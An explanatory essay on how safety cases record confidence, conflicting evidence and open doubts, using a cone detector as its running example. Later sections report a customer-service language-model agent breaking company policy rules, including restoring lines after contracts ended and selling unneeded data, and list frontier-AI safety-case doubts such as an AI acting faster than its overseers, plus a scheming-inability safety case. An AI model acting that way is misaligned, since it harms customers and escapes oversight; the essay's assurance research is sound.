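Extreme cases show how such a rule can fail. One of the techniques represents confidence that a computation is correct as a weighted average of confidence in its specification and confidence in its proof. If the specification were certainly right and the proof certainly worthless, equal weights would give a middling score, even though the argument needs both to be sound.

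Graydon and Holloway accept that one counterexample doesn't prove a technique useless, because the technique might still do better on average than the alternatives. But worked examples can't show that it does, and they ask for evidence from controlled experiments or historical studies before anyone uses such numbers to decide whether a critical system may enter service. The 2026 semantics also rests on a small worked example, so it doesn't provide that evidence. Citing Graydon and Holloway, Herd, Zacchi and Burton concede that no formalism can by itself guarantee the confidence it calculates.

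Bloomfield and Rushby suggested in 2022 that the techniques failed because they were meant both to judge whether an argument is logically sound and to measure confidence in it. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore check soundness first, and the argument with the worthless proof would fail that check. They also overstated the finding by saying that all twelve techniques could give implausible results.

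Their own first method had a different problem. It multiplied the confidence in all the claims below a step. If a step has three subclaims and a side claim, each with a confidence of 0.99, confidence in the conclusion is 0.99⁴, or 0.96. With each further level of the same kind, it falls to 0.85, then 0.52, then 0.07. An argument resting on 256 well-supported claims would therefore look almost worthless, and one with less evidence could look better.

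In December 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending this method for general use. Their new method takes account of why a step has several subclaims. If two subclaims address the same concern in different ways, for example by testing and by analysis of the code, having both can raise confidence. They report that the new method avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, but that doesn't provide the experiments Graydon and Holloway asked for.

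Cumulative fusion also assumes that sources don't share evidence, but Herd and colleagues point out that several metrics often rely on the same data or model. If two reports described the same 2,440 cones and an assessor fused them as independent, the uncertainty would halve even though no more cones had been tested. Averaging fusion avoids this when the sources share all their evidence. Partial overlap is harder, and Herd and colleagues leave a systematic treatment of it to future work. Fusion also has problems when sources contradict each other.

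Someone also has to supply the numbers. The small argument above has only three pieces of evidence but seven links, each of which needs two conditional opinions. Herd and colleagues used the same pair for every supporting step because their paper was not about how to obtain them. In a real case, experts would have to judge each one, often without data. The results can still look precise. The opinion about the camera came from a six-word phrase, but it has three decimal places and an uncertainty of 0.075, which is what about 25 observations would give.

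Precise figures and words can both hide weak knowledge. Bloomfield and Rushby give a historical example of each. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, engineers had serious concerns about how its seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that left out much of what was unknown. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, decision-makers understood the phrase "fair chance" differently. This disagreement, which a number would at least have exposed, contributed to the failure.

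Barrett and colleagues add that a probability for the top claim can help a developer see which doubts matter most and when it has done enough assurance work. The first use requires less accuracy. If better evidence on one link would raise belief in the top claim much more than better evidence on another, this may still be true when all the inputs are somewhat wrong. Deciding that the work is finished requires an accurate final figure, and nobody has validated the methods well enough for that.

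Few practitioners use these methods. Herd and colleagues cite a recent study in which the main concern was the extra effort, combined with a lack of guidance on how to produce and interpret the numbers. They think engineers need an intuitive way to translate between opinions and ordinary levels of confidence, and tools that do most of the calculation.

### Putting the probability inside the claim

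When a case is meant to establish a figure such as a reliability, Bloomfield and Rushby instead recommend stating the figure in the top claim and justifying it in the argument, usually by citing an established statistical theory. They call this an internal assessment. An external assessment attaches a probability to a claim from outside. For example, the probability in "the system works in at least 99.9% of uses" is internal, while the one in "we are 99.9% confident that the system has no critical faults" is external.

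The claim that the detector finds at least 94% of highway cones already has this form. The 94% describes the detector, including the role of chance in whether it finds any particular cone. The assessor uses the label to express what they know separately. This avoids the confusion in the opinion about the cone detector, where disbelief recorded missed cones instead of evidence against the requirement. The assessor can justify the step from the test to the claim by citing the theory of confidence intervals, with side claims that the test cones are independent and represent those on highways.

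Those side claims still need judgement, and an internal assessment puts no number on it. Bloomfield and Rushby see a use for external probabilities here, for example in deciding how much less evidence to require for a less critical system. They also show how confidence could reduce the amount of testing, using the formula

probability of failure = probability of failure if faulty × probability of being faulty.

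Suppose a system is allowed to fail in at most 1 in 1,000 uses. If assurance work justifies 90% confidence that it has no faults, testers need to show only that a faulty version would fail in at most 1 in 100. At 95% confidence, that takes 299 trials without a failure instead of 2,995.

This saving applies only to a system that might have no faults. The cone detector missed 106 cones in testing, so nobody can be 90% confident that it has no faults. Its requirement has to state how often the detector may fail, and the evidence has to be about that rate.

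## What happens when the evidence conflicts?

Suppose two laboratories each test the same detector on 100 objects. Laboratory A records 90 hits, while laboratory B records 10. If nobody knows which result to believe, the evidence is insufficient, just as it would be if nobody had tested the detector. An untested detector should be tested, but when two tests contradict each other, somebody should find out why, because repeating both would probably just repeat the disagreement.

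A single score hides this difference. Diemert and Weber (2025) say numerical methods are appealing because they can sum up confidence in one or a few numbers. The table shows what a single score leaves out, using the formulas of Subjective Logic with the usual prior weight of 2 and a base rate of 0.5.

| Evidence | Opinion (b, d, u) | Expected probability |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 |
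| Laboratory A alone | (0.88, 0.10, 0.02) | 0.89 |
| Laboratory B alone | (0.10, 0.88, 0.02) | 0.11 |
| A and B fused | (0.495, 0.495, 0.01) | 0.5 |
| One test with 100 hits and 100 misses | (0.495, 0.495, 0.01) | 0.5 |

Cumulative fusion, which Herd and colleagues use for independent sources, adds up the counts. The total is 100 hits and 100 misses, so belief and disbelief are each 100/202 and uncertainty is 2/202. The expected probability is 0.5, the same as with no tests. The full opinion distinguishes conflict from ignorance, but it is identical to the opinion from a single test in which the detector found half of the objects, so it doesn't show that the laboratories disagreed.

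Fusion also halves the uncertainty, even though the sources disagree. The middle 95% of the fused Beta distribution runs from 43% to 57%, which excludes both measured rates. If the true rate were 50% in both laboratories, the chance of 90 or more hits in 100 would be less than 1 in 10¹⁶. Averaging fusion gives (0.49, 0.49, 0.02), which avoids the false gain in certainty but still hides the disagreement. An assessor should therefore compare the sources before fusing them and keep the separate opinions on record.

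### Separate values for "both" and "neither"

In 1977 the philosopher Nuel Belnap published a logic for a computer that receives reports from several sources, some of which may be wrong. For each statement, the computer records whether any source has reported it true and whether any source has reported it false. The four possible values are therefore true only, false only, both and neither. The claim on which the laboratory results conflict would get "both", and an untested claim would get "neither".

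The two records also determine the values of compound statements. "A and B" counts as reported true if sources have reported both A and B true, and as reported false if a source has reported either of them false. Belnap's logic drops the classical rule that anything follows from a contradiction. Under that rule, two conflicting reports about a camera would be enough to prove that the brakes work.

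However, its rules can give a verdict that a safety assessor would not want. Suppose the laboratories disagree about whether a detector meets its recall requirement, and nobody has tested it for phantom detections. The recall requirement has the value "both" and the phantom requirement "neither". The combined requirement counts as reported false because one source reported the recall requirement false, and it doesn't count as reported true because no source has reported the phantom requirement true. Its value is therefore "false only", although the one unfavourable report may be wrong.

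Belnap's values record what sources have reported, not how strong the evidence is. An assessor can still use the distinction by marking each insufficient leaf claim "conflicting" or "missing" and passing only the label "insufficient" up the argument.

### When combining evidence gives an absurd answer

Dempster–Shafer theory, one of the foundations of Subjective Logic, lets each source divide a total weight of 1 among the possible answers. A source can also give weight to a set of answers when it cannot choose between them. Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying each weight from one by each weight from the other. It discards the products for incompatible answers, whose total is called K, and scales up the rest:

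combined weight of an answer = sum of the products that agree on it / (1 − K).

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, showed that Dempster's rule can give badly wrong results when sources conflict. Suppose one doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour, while another gives a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. A tumour is the only diagnosis they both allow, with a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. All the other products pair incompatible diagnoses, so the conflict K is 0.9999. Dividing 0.0001 by 1 − K gives a tumour a combined weight of 100%, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

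The result follows if both doctors are infallible, because each has given the other's main diagnosis a probability of zero. But doctors make mistakes. If each puts 98% on the main diagnosis, 1% on a tumour and leaves 1% uncommitted, the same rule gives meningitis and concussion 49% each and a tumour only 1.5%. This small allowance for error removes the absurdity, which is a good reason to discount every source a little before combining it with others.

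*Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes other remedies. Yager's rule moves the conflicting weight to the set of all possible answers, so the doctors' disagreement becomes almost complete ignorance. Dubois and Prade's rule assigns 98% to "meningitis or concussion", which records what the doctors disagreed about. Murphy's method averages the sources before combining them. This makes meningitis and concussion equally likely, but the result doesn't show that neither doctor thought so.

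K is an unreliable signal of conflict because it can be well above zero even when sources agree perfectly. It is 0.79 for laboratories A and B, and zero whenever one of the sources has no evidence. But two laboratories that each found exactly 50 of 100 objects would have a K of 0.48, because K compares the belief of one with the disbelief of the other. Li and colleagues also criticise K as too coarse when sources give weight to sets of answers.

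Their own method weights each source by its record in similar situations, since a source that misleads in one context may be dependable in another. They tested it on 16 public data sets, with decision trees as the sources, and it ranked best on average against eleven other methods. The weights based on past performance contributed more than any other component. However, calculating them requires many past cases in which the right answer later became known. A safety assessor with two laboratory reports has no such set of cases and has to investigate the disagreement directly.

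### Are the two results about the same claim?

Two results can contradict each other only if they are about the same thing. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) lists typical doubts about test results, such as that the method for deciding whether a test passed may be wrong, or that the results may come from a different version of the system. The table applies these and similar doubts to two invented tests of the cone detector.

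| What may differ | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Population | One laboratory filmed mostly by day, the other mostly by night | Compare the results condition by condition |
| Metric | One counts each cone once, the other counts every frame | Score both sets of outputs in the same way |
| Labels | Only one labelled cones lying flat on the road | Have the same people relabel a sample from each set |
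| Model version | Only one tested the lighter software that runs in the car | Rerun both test sets on the same version |

Suppose the detector must find at least 90% of highway cones. It detects 943 of 1,000 in laboratory A's test and 783 of 1,000 in laboratory B's. The first result is supportive and the second is refuting, and both differ from 90% by much more than chance could explain. The assessor then splits the results by day and night.

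| | Day | Night | All cones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A | 874 of 900 (97%) | 69 of 100 (69%) | 943 of 1,000 (94%) |
| Laboratory B | 290 of 300 (97%) | 493 of 700 (70%) | 783 of 1,000 (78%) |
| Both | 1,164 of 1,200 (97%) | 562 of 800 (70%) | 1,726 of 2,000 (86%) |

The laboratories' results agree closely for day and for night, and they conflicted overall only because the laboratories used different mixes of the two. The assessor can replace the original claim with two narrower ones. The evidence supports the claim that the detector finds at least 90% of cones by day and refutes the claim that it does so by night.

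Pooling the tests would have given a detection rate of 86% and apparently refuted the original claim. But that figure depends on the laboratories' choice to film 40% of their cones at night. If only 10% of highway cones stand in the dark, the detector would find about 94% of all cones and meet the requirement, as it would for any share up to about 26%. It would still miss three in ten cones at night, so the team should keep the two claims separate.

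A split can also be misleading. An assessor who tries enough ways of dividing the data will probably, by chance, find one that seems to explain the disagreement, especially if some of the groups are small. The explanation is more convincing if somebody proposed it before looking at the split results, or if it holds for new cones. If the laboratories had still disagreed about night-time recall, the assessor would have had to check the labels, metrics and versions.

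### The life of a defeater

Assurance 2.0 provides a way to record such an investigation. Bloomfield and colleagues call any concern about a safety case a doubt, and a doubt is a defeater that nobody has investigated yet. The conflict over the cone detector would go through these steps:

1. **A reviewer raises the doubt.** The reviewer attaches a note to the 90% claim that laboratory B's result contradicts it. A vaguer concern, such as a feeling that something is missing, would also be acceptable at this point. The claim immediately becomes insufficient.
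2. **The team investigates.** It sharpens the doubt into a specific counterclaim, that the detector finds fewer than 90% of cones at night, and builds a small argument for it from the test results.
3. **The team confirms or refutes the defeater.** Here the evidence confirms it, so the team has to change the argument and perhaps the system. It could narrow the claim to daylight and have software switch the driving function off at sunset. For a minor flaw, it could instead accept a residual risk and justify that decision. If laboratory B had tested an obsolete version, the team could have refuted the defeater and restored the claim's earlier label.
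4. **The team keeps the record.** It marks the defeater as addressed, and the software then treats it as a comment. The claim it attacked has changed, so the team adds a description of the original problem and how it was solved.

The 90% claim is labelled insufficient both while the team is still investigating the defeater and after the team has confirmed it. A reader therefore has to check the defeater's own label to know whether the team should finish the investigation or repair the case.

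A team can refute one defeater with another, provided the new one raises a different concern. For example, "Laboratory B tested an obsolete version" is a useful reply because somebody can check it, whereas "The detector does not fail at night" only restates the disputed claim. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that such replies could go back and forth without achieving anything.

When there are several doubts, or defeaters, the team has to decide which to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues give an example with hypothetical probabilities, in which refuting one defeater would raise confidence in the claim above it from 0.17 to 0.25, while refuting another would raise it only to 0.20. If both took the same effort, the team would start with the first.

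Developers may overlook doubts about their own work. *Assurance 2.0* suggests asking a separate team to build a counter-case, an argument that the claim is false. That team may find unexpected defeaters because it has a different viewpoint, but a completely independent counter-case may be structured so differently that many of its objections are irrelevant.

### Counting the doubts ruled out

In eliminative argumentation, a team lists the reasons to doubt that a system is safe and tries to rule them out, rather than arguing directly that it is safe. Francis Bacon proposed this approach for scientific theories in 1620. Goodenough and colleagues adapted it to safety cases, using a measure of confidence that the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen had developed and that they call a Baconian probability. If the team has ruled out i of n doubts, its confidence is i/n.

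In one example, a program has four blocks of code, and the claim is that no block contains an error so serious that running the block always reveals it. One successful test runs three of the blocks. This rules out the doubts about those blocks, so confidence rises from 0/4 to 3/4.

A score of 3/4 means that the test ruled out three doubts and gave no information about the fourth, not that the claim is 75% likely to be true. Simplifying 2/4 to 1/2 would change the number of remaining doubts from two to one. A score of 0/4 means that the team has not ruled out any doubts, not that the claim is false. In this respect, the count represents ignorance better than a probability, for which zero means impossible.

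The count is also a useful check on testing. A test that rules out no doubt adds nothing, however many times it passes.

The main objection is that the score depends on which doubts somebody has listed. Suppose a team has ruled out eight of ten. If it divides one of these eight into five narrower doubts, the score rises from 8/10 to 12/14 without any new evidence. If it searches harder and finds ten more doubts, the score drops to 8/20, although the team now understands the system better. This gives teams a reason not to look for more doubts. Goodenough and colleagues accept that a list of doubts is never complete and compare it to a list of hazards, which may always grow with experience.

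The count also gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that the method does not define how much confidence grows when a team resolves a doubt. A case that scores 9/10 could be nearly finished, or its one unresolved doubt could be whether the detector works at night.

fortiss' *Quantitative Assessment of Assurance Cases* describes a software tool that calculates belief, disbelief and uncertainty from counts of defeaters. In its example, the team has ruled out 15 of 29 defeaters for the top goal. The other 14 should add to uncertainty if nobody has investigated them, but any that the team has confirmed might add to disbelief. The count is 15/29 in both cases, so the assessor also needs to know the status of each defeater.

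### Moving belief to disbelief or to uncertainty

A confirmed defeater affects a claim differently depending on what it attacks. Goodenough and colleagues distinguish three kinds of defeater and illustrate them with the argument that Harry is a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda.

| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Harry | The cone detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The conclusion | He renounced his citizenship | A sound test shows that it misses too many cones |
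| Undercutting | The step from evidence to conclusion | His parents were foreigners who had not settled there, so birth in Bermuda was not enough | The test cones do not represent highway cones |
| Undermining | The evidence | He was really born in London | The labels are wrong |

Only the rebutting defeater shows that the conclusion is false. Harry might be British for some other reason even if his parents were foreigners or he was born in London.

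*Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) provides two operators that can express this difference. Both reduce belief in a claim when there is belief in the challenge to it. The refuting challenger moves the lost belief to disbelief and, as Herd and Heinemann explain, leaves uncertainty unchanged, while the sceptical challenger moves it to uncertainty.

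For a simplified example, suppose the opinion about a claim is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and a challenge removes half of the belief. The refuting challenger gives (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), and the sceptical challenger gives (0.4, 0.1, 0.5). With a base rate of 0.5, the expected probability falls from 0.85 to 0.45 in the first case and to 0.65 in the second. The first result suggests that the detector needs repair, and the second that the team needs better evidence. The formulas don't determine which operator to use, so somebody has to decide what the defeater attacks and how strongly to believe it.

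*Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) still lists the inability to account for defeaters as a limitation of numerical methods, even though Diemert co-authored the 2025 paper. Diemert's alternative, Certus, lets assessors use deliberately vague phrases such as "very high belief" and define how belief and challenges combine. This avoids unjustified numerical precision, but assessors still have to choose which phrase to use. Diemert evaluated Certus through a series of analyses and one case study.

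### Defeater Cards

Later readers can learn from an old doubt only if it was recorded properly. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for documenting defeaters, such as recording the source of a doubt and the reason for dismissing it. They also designed a standard form based on six questions. The table lists the form's fields, with invented entries for the doubt about the cone detector at night.

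| Part of the card | Fields | Possible entries |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Identifier, tag, type, version, date, status | Evidence-based; mitigated |
| What? | Affected claim or evidence, description, source | The 90% claim; low recall at night; two laboratory reports |
| Why? | Rationale, underlying assumptions, severity and potential impact | The original claim assumed similar recall by day and night; high severity |
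| Who? | Automated tools, people and their expertise | Two assessors with experience of machine vision |
| When? | Trigger, frequency, stage of the life cycle | Darkness; every night; found in testing |
| Where? | Component, operating context | Cone detector; unlit highways |
| How? | Monitoring and mitigation, their reliability and validity, limitations, residual risks | Switch off at sunset; dark tunnels remain a risk |
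| Additional comments | Notes | The laboratories agreed once the assessors split the results |

The form makes it harder to leave a doubt vague. Gohar and colleagues found that several published defeaters amounted to little more than "unless it doesn't work". Rohlinger and colleagues give a similar example, a machine-written doubt about cruise control that got no marks for location because it didn't identify a specific claim. The "What?" part of a card would have required one.

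One published card describes a drone that combines radar, cameras and radio signals to avoid other aircraft. The safety argument relied on the sensors compensating for one another's errors. According to the card, poorly calibrated sensors can instead reinforce those errors, so the system switches between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. This happened in 15 of 100 test missions. The proposed mitigation keeps the camera from pointing too close to the sun. That may help with glare, but it would not address radar clutter, which the card also lists as a cause. A reviewer can spot this gap because the causes and the mitigation are on the same page.

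A complete card may still contain errors. The disputed claim is labelled C3.2 on the drone card but G1.2 in the accompanying text. A mistake like this could send a reviewer to the wrong part of a large safety case. Software that fills in the identifier automatically might prevent it.

So far, the evaluation shows only that the people who designed the form can use it. Gohar and colleagues applied it to the drone and to a molecular program, in which DNA reactions carry out a computation, and published twelve more cards covering seven systems. They leave user studies to future work. Nobody has yet shown that assessors who use the cards find more faults, agree more often or resolve conflicts faster, or that these benefits would justify the time needed to fill in the cards.

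Gohar and colleagues also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team lists minor doubts and omits serious ones to make its case look robust. A card can show how the team handled a doubt that somebody raised, but a reviewer still has to search independently for any that are missing.

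## How are gaps kept visible, and what may be decided meanwhile?

Labelling a claim records what people know about it, which is separate from deciding what to do. That decision is often a yes or no, such as whether the car may use its cone detector tonight. A company can have a rule that forbids use whenever the evidence for a required claim is insufficient. Forbidding use under this rule does not mean that the detector failed, and it should not be recorded as a failure.

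The reason for a "no" still matters, because refuting evidence calls for a redesign, while insufficient evidence calls for better tests. A premature redesign might replace a detector that was good enough, and would make the existing results less useful, because tests of the old model are only weak evidence about a new one.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, write a decision rule for this situation:

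take action D if and only if Conf(D | E) > τ(D).

Conf(D | E) is the confidence, from 0 to 1, that evidence E justifies action D, and τ(D) is a threshold that depends on what is at stake. An organisation must set the threshold in advance. If confidence is below the threshold, the organisation can gather more evidence, delay the decision or add safeguards that compensate for the gap.

In one example, two hospitals use the same diagnostic model, and both measure an accuracy of 94%. Hospital A introduced the model through a randomised rollout, logs each case in which a doctor overrules it, and watches for drift. Hospital B has only the accuracy figure. Nobody has shown that the model works any worse at B, but only A can defend its decision to use it. That decision depends on further claims, such as that patients do better than they did before, and B has no evidence about those.

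An organisation also has to specify a default action in the rule in advance, because the evidence may justify neither deploying a component nor withdrawing it. Without a default, a detector in the laboratory would stay there and one already on the road would keep running, simply because nobody had grounds to change anything.

### A sample record

The record below covers four requirements for the cone detector. The counts of 2,334 hits and 106 misses come from Herd and Heinemann. Entries marked with an asterisk are invented for illustration. The invented car needs a recall of 94% if radar backs up the camera and 97% if the camera works alone.

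| | 1. Day, with radar | 2. Day, camera alone | 3. Night, with radar | 4. Phantom cones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Finds at least 94% of cones* | Finds at least 97% of cones* | Finds at least 94% of cones* | Reports a phantom cone in fewer than 1% of frames* |
| Scope | Highways in daylight* | Highways in daylight* | Highways in darkness* | Highways in daylight* |
| Evidence for | Found 2,334 of 2,440 cones; an outside laboratory confirmed the labels and the mix of scenes* | None | None* | Supplier's test: 60 in 10,000 frames* |
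| Evidence against | None, after a search for difficult scenes* | Same test: 106 misses, when a recall of 97% would give about 73 | None* | Carmaker's test: 180 in 10,000 frames* |
| Label | Supportive | Refuting | Insufficient | Insufficient |
| Reason for gap | No gap | No gap | Nobody has tested at night* | The two tests conflict* |
| What would close it | Nothing needed | Nothing; the detector must improve | A test with about 1,600 separate cones at night* | Scoring both recordings by the same rule* |
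| Owner | Safety manager* | Model developers* | Test team* | Test team* |
| Expiry | Next model version, or 12 months* | Next model version* | 3 months* | 1 month* |

A supportive or refuting label lapses on its expiry date unless somebody confirms that it still applies. The owner of an open gap must close it or explain the delay by the gap's expiry date.

The 1,600 cones come from the same formula as the earlier estimates. A sample of that size gives a 90% chance of showing that recall is at least 94%, if recall at night equals the 95.66% in the original test. Herd and Heinemann ran a short night-time scene in simulation, but their monitor counted the frames in which the detector missed at least half of the cones, and that count is too coarse for a 94% requirement.

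The decisions belong in a separate list:

- **Day, with radar:** not yet, because the evidence for claim 4 is insufficient.
- **Day, camera alone:** no, because the evidence refutes claim 2.
- **Night, with radar:** not yet, because the evidence for claim 3 is insufficient and nobody has written a claim about phantom cones at night.

A record can show gaps only in claims that somebody has written down. The claim about phantom cones at night is missing, so it has no column in the record, and someone who read only the table would overlook it.

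A single score would hide much more. The evidence supports one of the four claims, so the pass rate is 25%, but it would also be 25% if tests had refuted the other three. If the team counts only the claims with a clear result, the rate rises to 50%. If it then drops claim 2 because no car will use the camera alone, the rate reaches 100%, even though nobody knows how well the detector works in the dark. The average recall of 95.66% doesn't show this gap either.

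The reason for a gap should have its own entry because a blank can have several causes. *Beyond survivorship bias* (Dunn and Beltran, 2026) discusses models that predict whether a new drug will be safe. These models learn from compounds that chemists chose to test. Data on other compounds are missing because chemists dropped them after an early warning of toxicity, because they couldn't make them, or because companies never released the results of completed studies. All three causes leave the same blank, but only the early warning gives any reason to suspect harm.

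AI systems that generate new molecules can now propose compounds like the ones chemists avoided. Dunn and Beltran call the lack of recorded failures for these compounds "a blind spot, not a safe zone". Statisticians can often correct for a group that is rare in the data by giving its members more weight. But if chemists never tested any compound of a certain kind, there is nothing to weight, and only new evidence or further assumptions can fill the gap.

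### A ledger for language-model agents

Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, applies a similar record to an AI agent that handles customer service for a telephone company. The data are 456 published runs, in which the agent attempted 114 tasks four times each with a simulated customer. Huang drew up 20 rules from the company's policy and checked every run against them. Each obligation in the resulting ledger has one of three statuses:

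- **Established:** the evidence meets conditions for acceptance that the assessor has specified.
- **Addressed but not established:** an available method could settle the obligation, but the conditions are not met.
- **Unaddressed:** none of the methods in use could settle it.

The ledger also records a reason for each gap, such as an observed violation, too few relevant cases, missing evidence, an unresolved assumption, or evidence about a different system. It distinguishes checks that nobody has run from checks that revealed no problem.

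These statuses don't match the three labels exactly. The table compares them for several of Huang's entries. The "gate" is software that blocks a forbidden action before the agent can carry it out.

| Obligation | Status in the ledger | Reason | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make at most one tool call per message | Established for these runs | No violation in 456 runs | Supportive |
| Never restore a phone line after reading that its contract has ended | Addressed but not established | Violated in 30 of the 32 runs where it applied | Refuting |
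| The same rule, with the gate | Established under stated assumptions | The gate blocks the action | Supportive |
| The other 19 rules, with the gate | Addressed, no evidence | Nobody has run the agent with the gate | Insufficient |
| Never restore a line whose contract really has ended, whatever the records show | Unaddressed | No method can check the true state | Insufficient |

The status "addressed but not established" covers both a rule the agent keeps breaking and rules nobody has yet tested in the new setting. A reader who saw only the status could not tell whether to repair the agent or test it, so the reason for the status has to stay next to it.

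The ledger also shows how much an average can conceal. Excluding a formatting rule that the agent broke in nearly every run, Huang's counts include 3,467 cases in which a rule applied to a run, and the agent complied in 2,927 (84%). But it complied with the rule about ended contracts in only two of 32 cases. The benchmark scored 22 of those 30 violations as successful runs because it checked the outcome and not how the agent reached it.

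The benchmark marked 231 of the 456 runs as failures. Three more checks brought the number of runs with at least one problem to 407. Huang does not count the remaining 49 runs as evidence of compliance, since each check can detect only its own kind of failure. In one run, for example, the agent looked up a customer's data use, found that plenty was left, said so, and then sold the customer more data for $2. The agent had followed the rule to check usage before a sale, so a supportive label for that rule would be correct, but it wouldn't show that the agent's sales were justified.

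The word "established" also needs care. Huang accepted a rule for these runs if it applied at least once and the agent never broke it. Even for the rule with no violations in 456 runs, the true violation rate could be as high as 2.6% at 95% confidence, because the four attempts at each task are not independent. Treating them as independent would give a misleadingly low limit of 0.66%.

### When the assessor cannot get in

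Sometimes evidence exists but the assessor isn't allowed to see it. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed a scheme in which outside assessors interview the people involved with an AI system and examine its data, code, models and documents. The assessors then give the whole system one of four grades:

1. Inadequate access to perform the evaluation.
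2. Adequate access, but the system does not meet baseline expectations.
3. Adequate access, and the system meets baseline expectations, but evidence that it meets best practice is lacking.
4. Adequate access, and the system meets best practice.

The wording draws on financial auditing, which makes the same distinction. An auditor who finds serious and pervasive errors in a company's accounts gives an adverse opinion, while one who can't get enough evidence may issue a disclaimer of opinion.

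Under the first grade, a lack of access counts as neither a failed test nor a passed one. The third grade is less clear, because evidence of best practice may be lacking either because the system falls short or because nobody has looked. A single grade for a whole system also can't show where access was missing. Kim and colleagues tried the scheme on a tool that tags business documents and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They interviewed 11 people, but none from the communities the systems affect, although the scheme lists those communities among the groups to consult. An assessor with good access to everything else would need to record such a gap separately.

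According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers of the most advanced AI models often update their systems without giving outside assessors the access they need to reassess the risk. Each grade should therefore include the version that the assessor examined.

### A table of open doubts

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) lists the defeaters in a safety case for a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. The table gives four of them in simplified wording.

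| Doubt | Status | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| The AI may act faster than its overseers can respond | Acknowledged, unresolved | High |
| Four protective properties may all fail for the same reason | Open, acknowledged | High |
| "Basic situational awareness" is too vague to test | Open | Moderate; a better definition could close it |
| The case assumed that oversight of people would work equally well for AI | Superseded | Low; stricter controls have replaced the assumption |

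Barrett and colleagues caution that an open defeater "should not be treated as evidence that the case will fail". It marks a place that needs more evidence or argument. They are right not to count it as refuting evidence, since nobody has shown that the AI would outrun its overseers. But a company that relies on oversight to prevent harm still has good reason not to deploy the agent while the first doubt is open.

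The severity column helps the company decide which doubt to work on first. The status column is less useful, because its wording varies and "open, acknowledged" may mean the same as "acknowledged, unresolved". The table also has no columns for an owner, a deadline or the evidence that would settle each doubt, so a doubt could stay on it indefinitely.

### What to do while a gap is open

Before running more tests, the team should ask whether any possible result would change the decision. It should start by scoring the two phantom-cone recordings by the same rule, which takes little work and could clear the car for daytime use with radar. The night test alone would not clear the car for night use, because the claim about phantom cones in the dark would still be missing.

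It could also **narrow the claim or the operating conditions**. If the car never uses the function at night, it doesn't need claim 3. That claim keeps its label, but the team has to support a new claim, that switching the function off is safe. According to its published scope (UL, 2023), UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles and other products that work without human supervision, requires a developer who excludes a condition to argue that the exclusion doesn't itself create an unacceptable risk.

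In the standard's example, a developer may exclude snow from the conditions in which a vehicle operates, but unexpected snow can still fall during a journey. The developer therefore argues in the safety case that the vehicle can stop in its lane despite the snow. The developer also needs evidence that snow is rare enough in that area for the extra risk from these stops to be acceptable. Similarly, a carmaker that excludes darkness would have to deal with tunnels and journeys that run past sunset.

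Dunn and Beltran suggest another way to narrow a model's use: limiting what it may decide. In their framework, an assessor may find the existing evidence sufficient, ask for more, or restrict the model's authority. For instance, a cone detector with an open gap could be allowed to slow the car but not to conclude that a lane is clear.

**A monitor or other safeguard** can make a system safer without showing whether the original claim is true. Huang's gate would have blocked all 30 restorations of lines whose contracts had ended. It guarantees this only if every such action passes through it and its information is up to date. It also can't make the agent take a step it has skipped, such as running a diagnostic test after a repair.

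Adding the gate also created new gaps in the evidence. When the gate refuses an action, the agent has to do something else, and the recorded runs don't show what that would be. There is therefore no evidence on the other 19 rules for the system with the gate. A carmaker that adds a monitor to the cone detector would likewise have to test the two together, because a monitor that brakes for every doubtful object may cause rear-end collisions. Measurements from such a monitor can later be used as evidence.

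If the gap can't be closed soon, a manager may accept a stated risk. The statement should use the worst value consistent with the evidence, not the best guess. After 300 trials without a failure, that value is a failure rate of about 1%. For a pilot with 200 uses, the manager should therefore plan for about two failures on average and decide whether they could harm people nearby. The risk is easier to accept if a trained driver is supervising. Herd and Heinemann mention staged deployment and additional human oversight as possible responses when confidence in a claim falls.

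An accepted risk may be one that nobody can control or detect, unlike an assumption under the DNV method. The record should therefore include the manager's name and an end date, and the label should stay "insufficient".

The last option is to **refuse** the component. This is the safest choice if people can do without it, but it may allow accidents that the component would have prevented. Refusing a backup warning system, for example, leaves pilots with no warning. Srivastava and Sah point out that organisations without enough evidence can err in both directions, by deploying systems with unmeasured risks or by giving up unmeasured benefits. A refusal should therefore list the missing evidence and set a date for reconsidering the decision. Otherwise somebody may later take it as proof that the component doesn't work.

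### Does "insufficient" protect developers who avoid testing?

A developer who suspects that a detector works badly at night has a reason not to test it then. A test might produce refuting evidence, but without one the evidence is still labelled "insufficient", which sounds much milder. If buyers and regulators punish only proven failures, a developer who tests honestly will be worse off than one who avoids testing.

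The usual reply is that the burden of proof stays with the developer. The detector can't be used until the developer shows that it is safe enough, even if nobody has shown that it is unsafe. Avoiding the night test then gains the developer nothing, because the car still can't drive at night.

Google DeepMind (GDM) had written that society, not the company, should decide what counts as severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* replies that, since society has reached no consensus, "the onus is on GDM" to specify the scale of harm its safety case covers.

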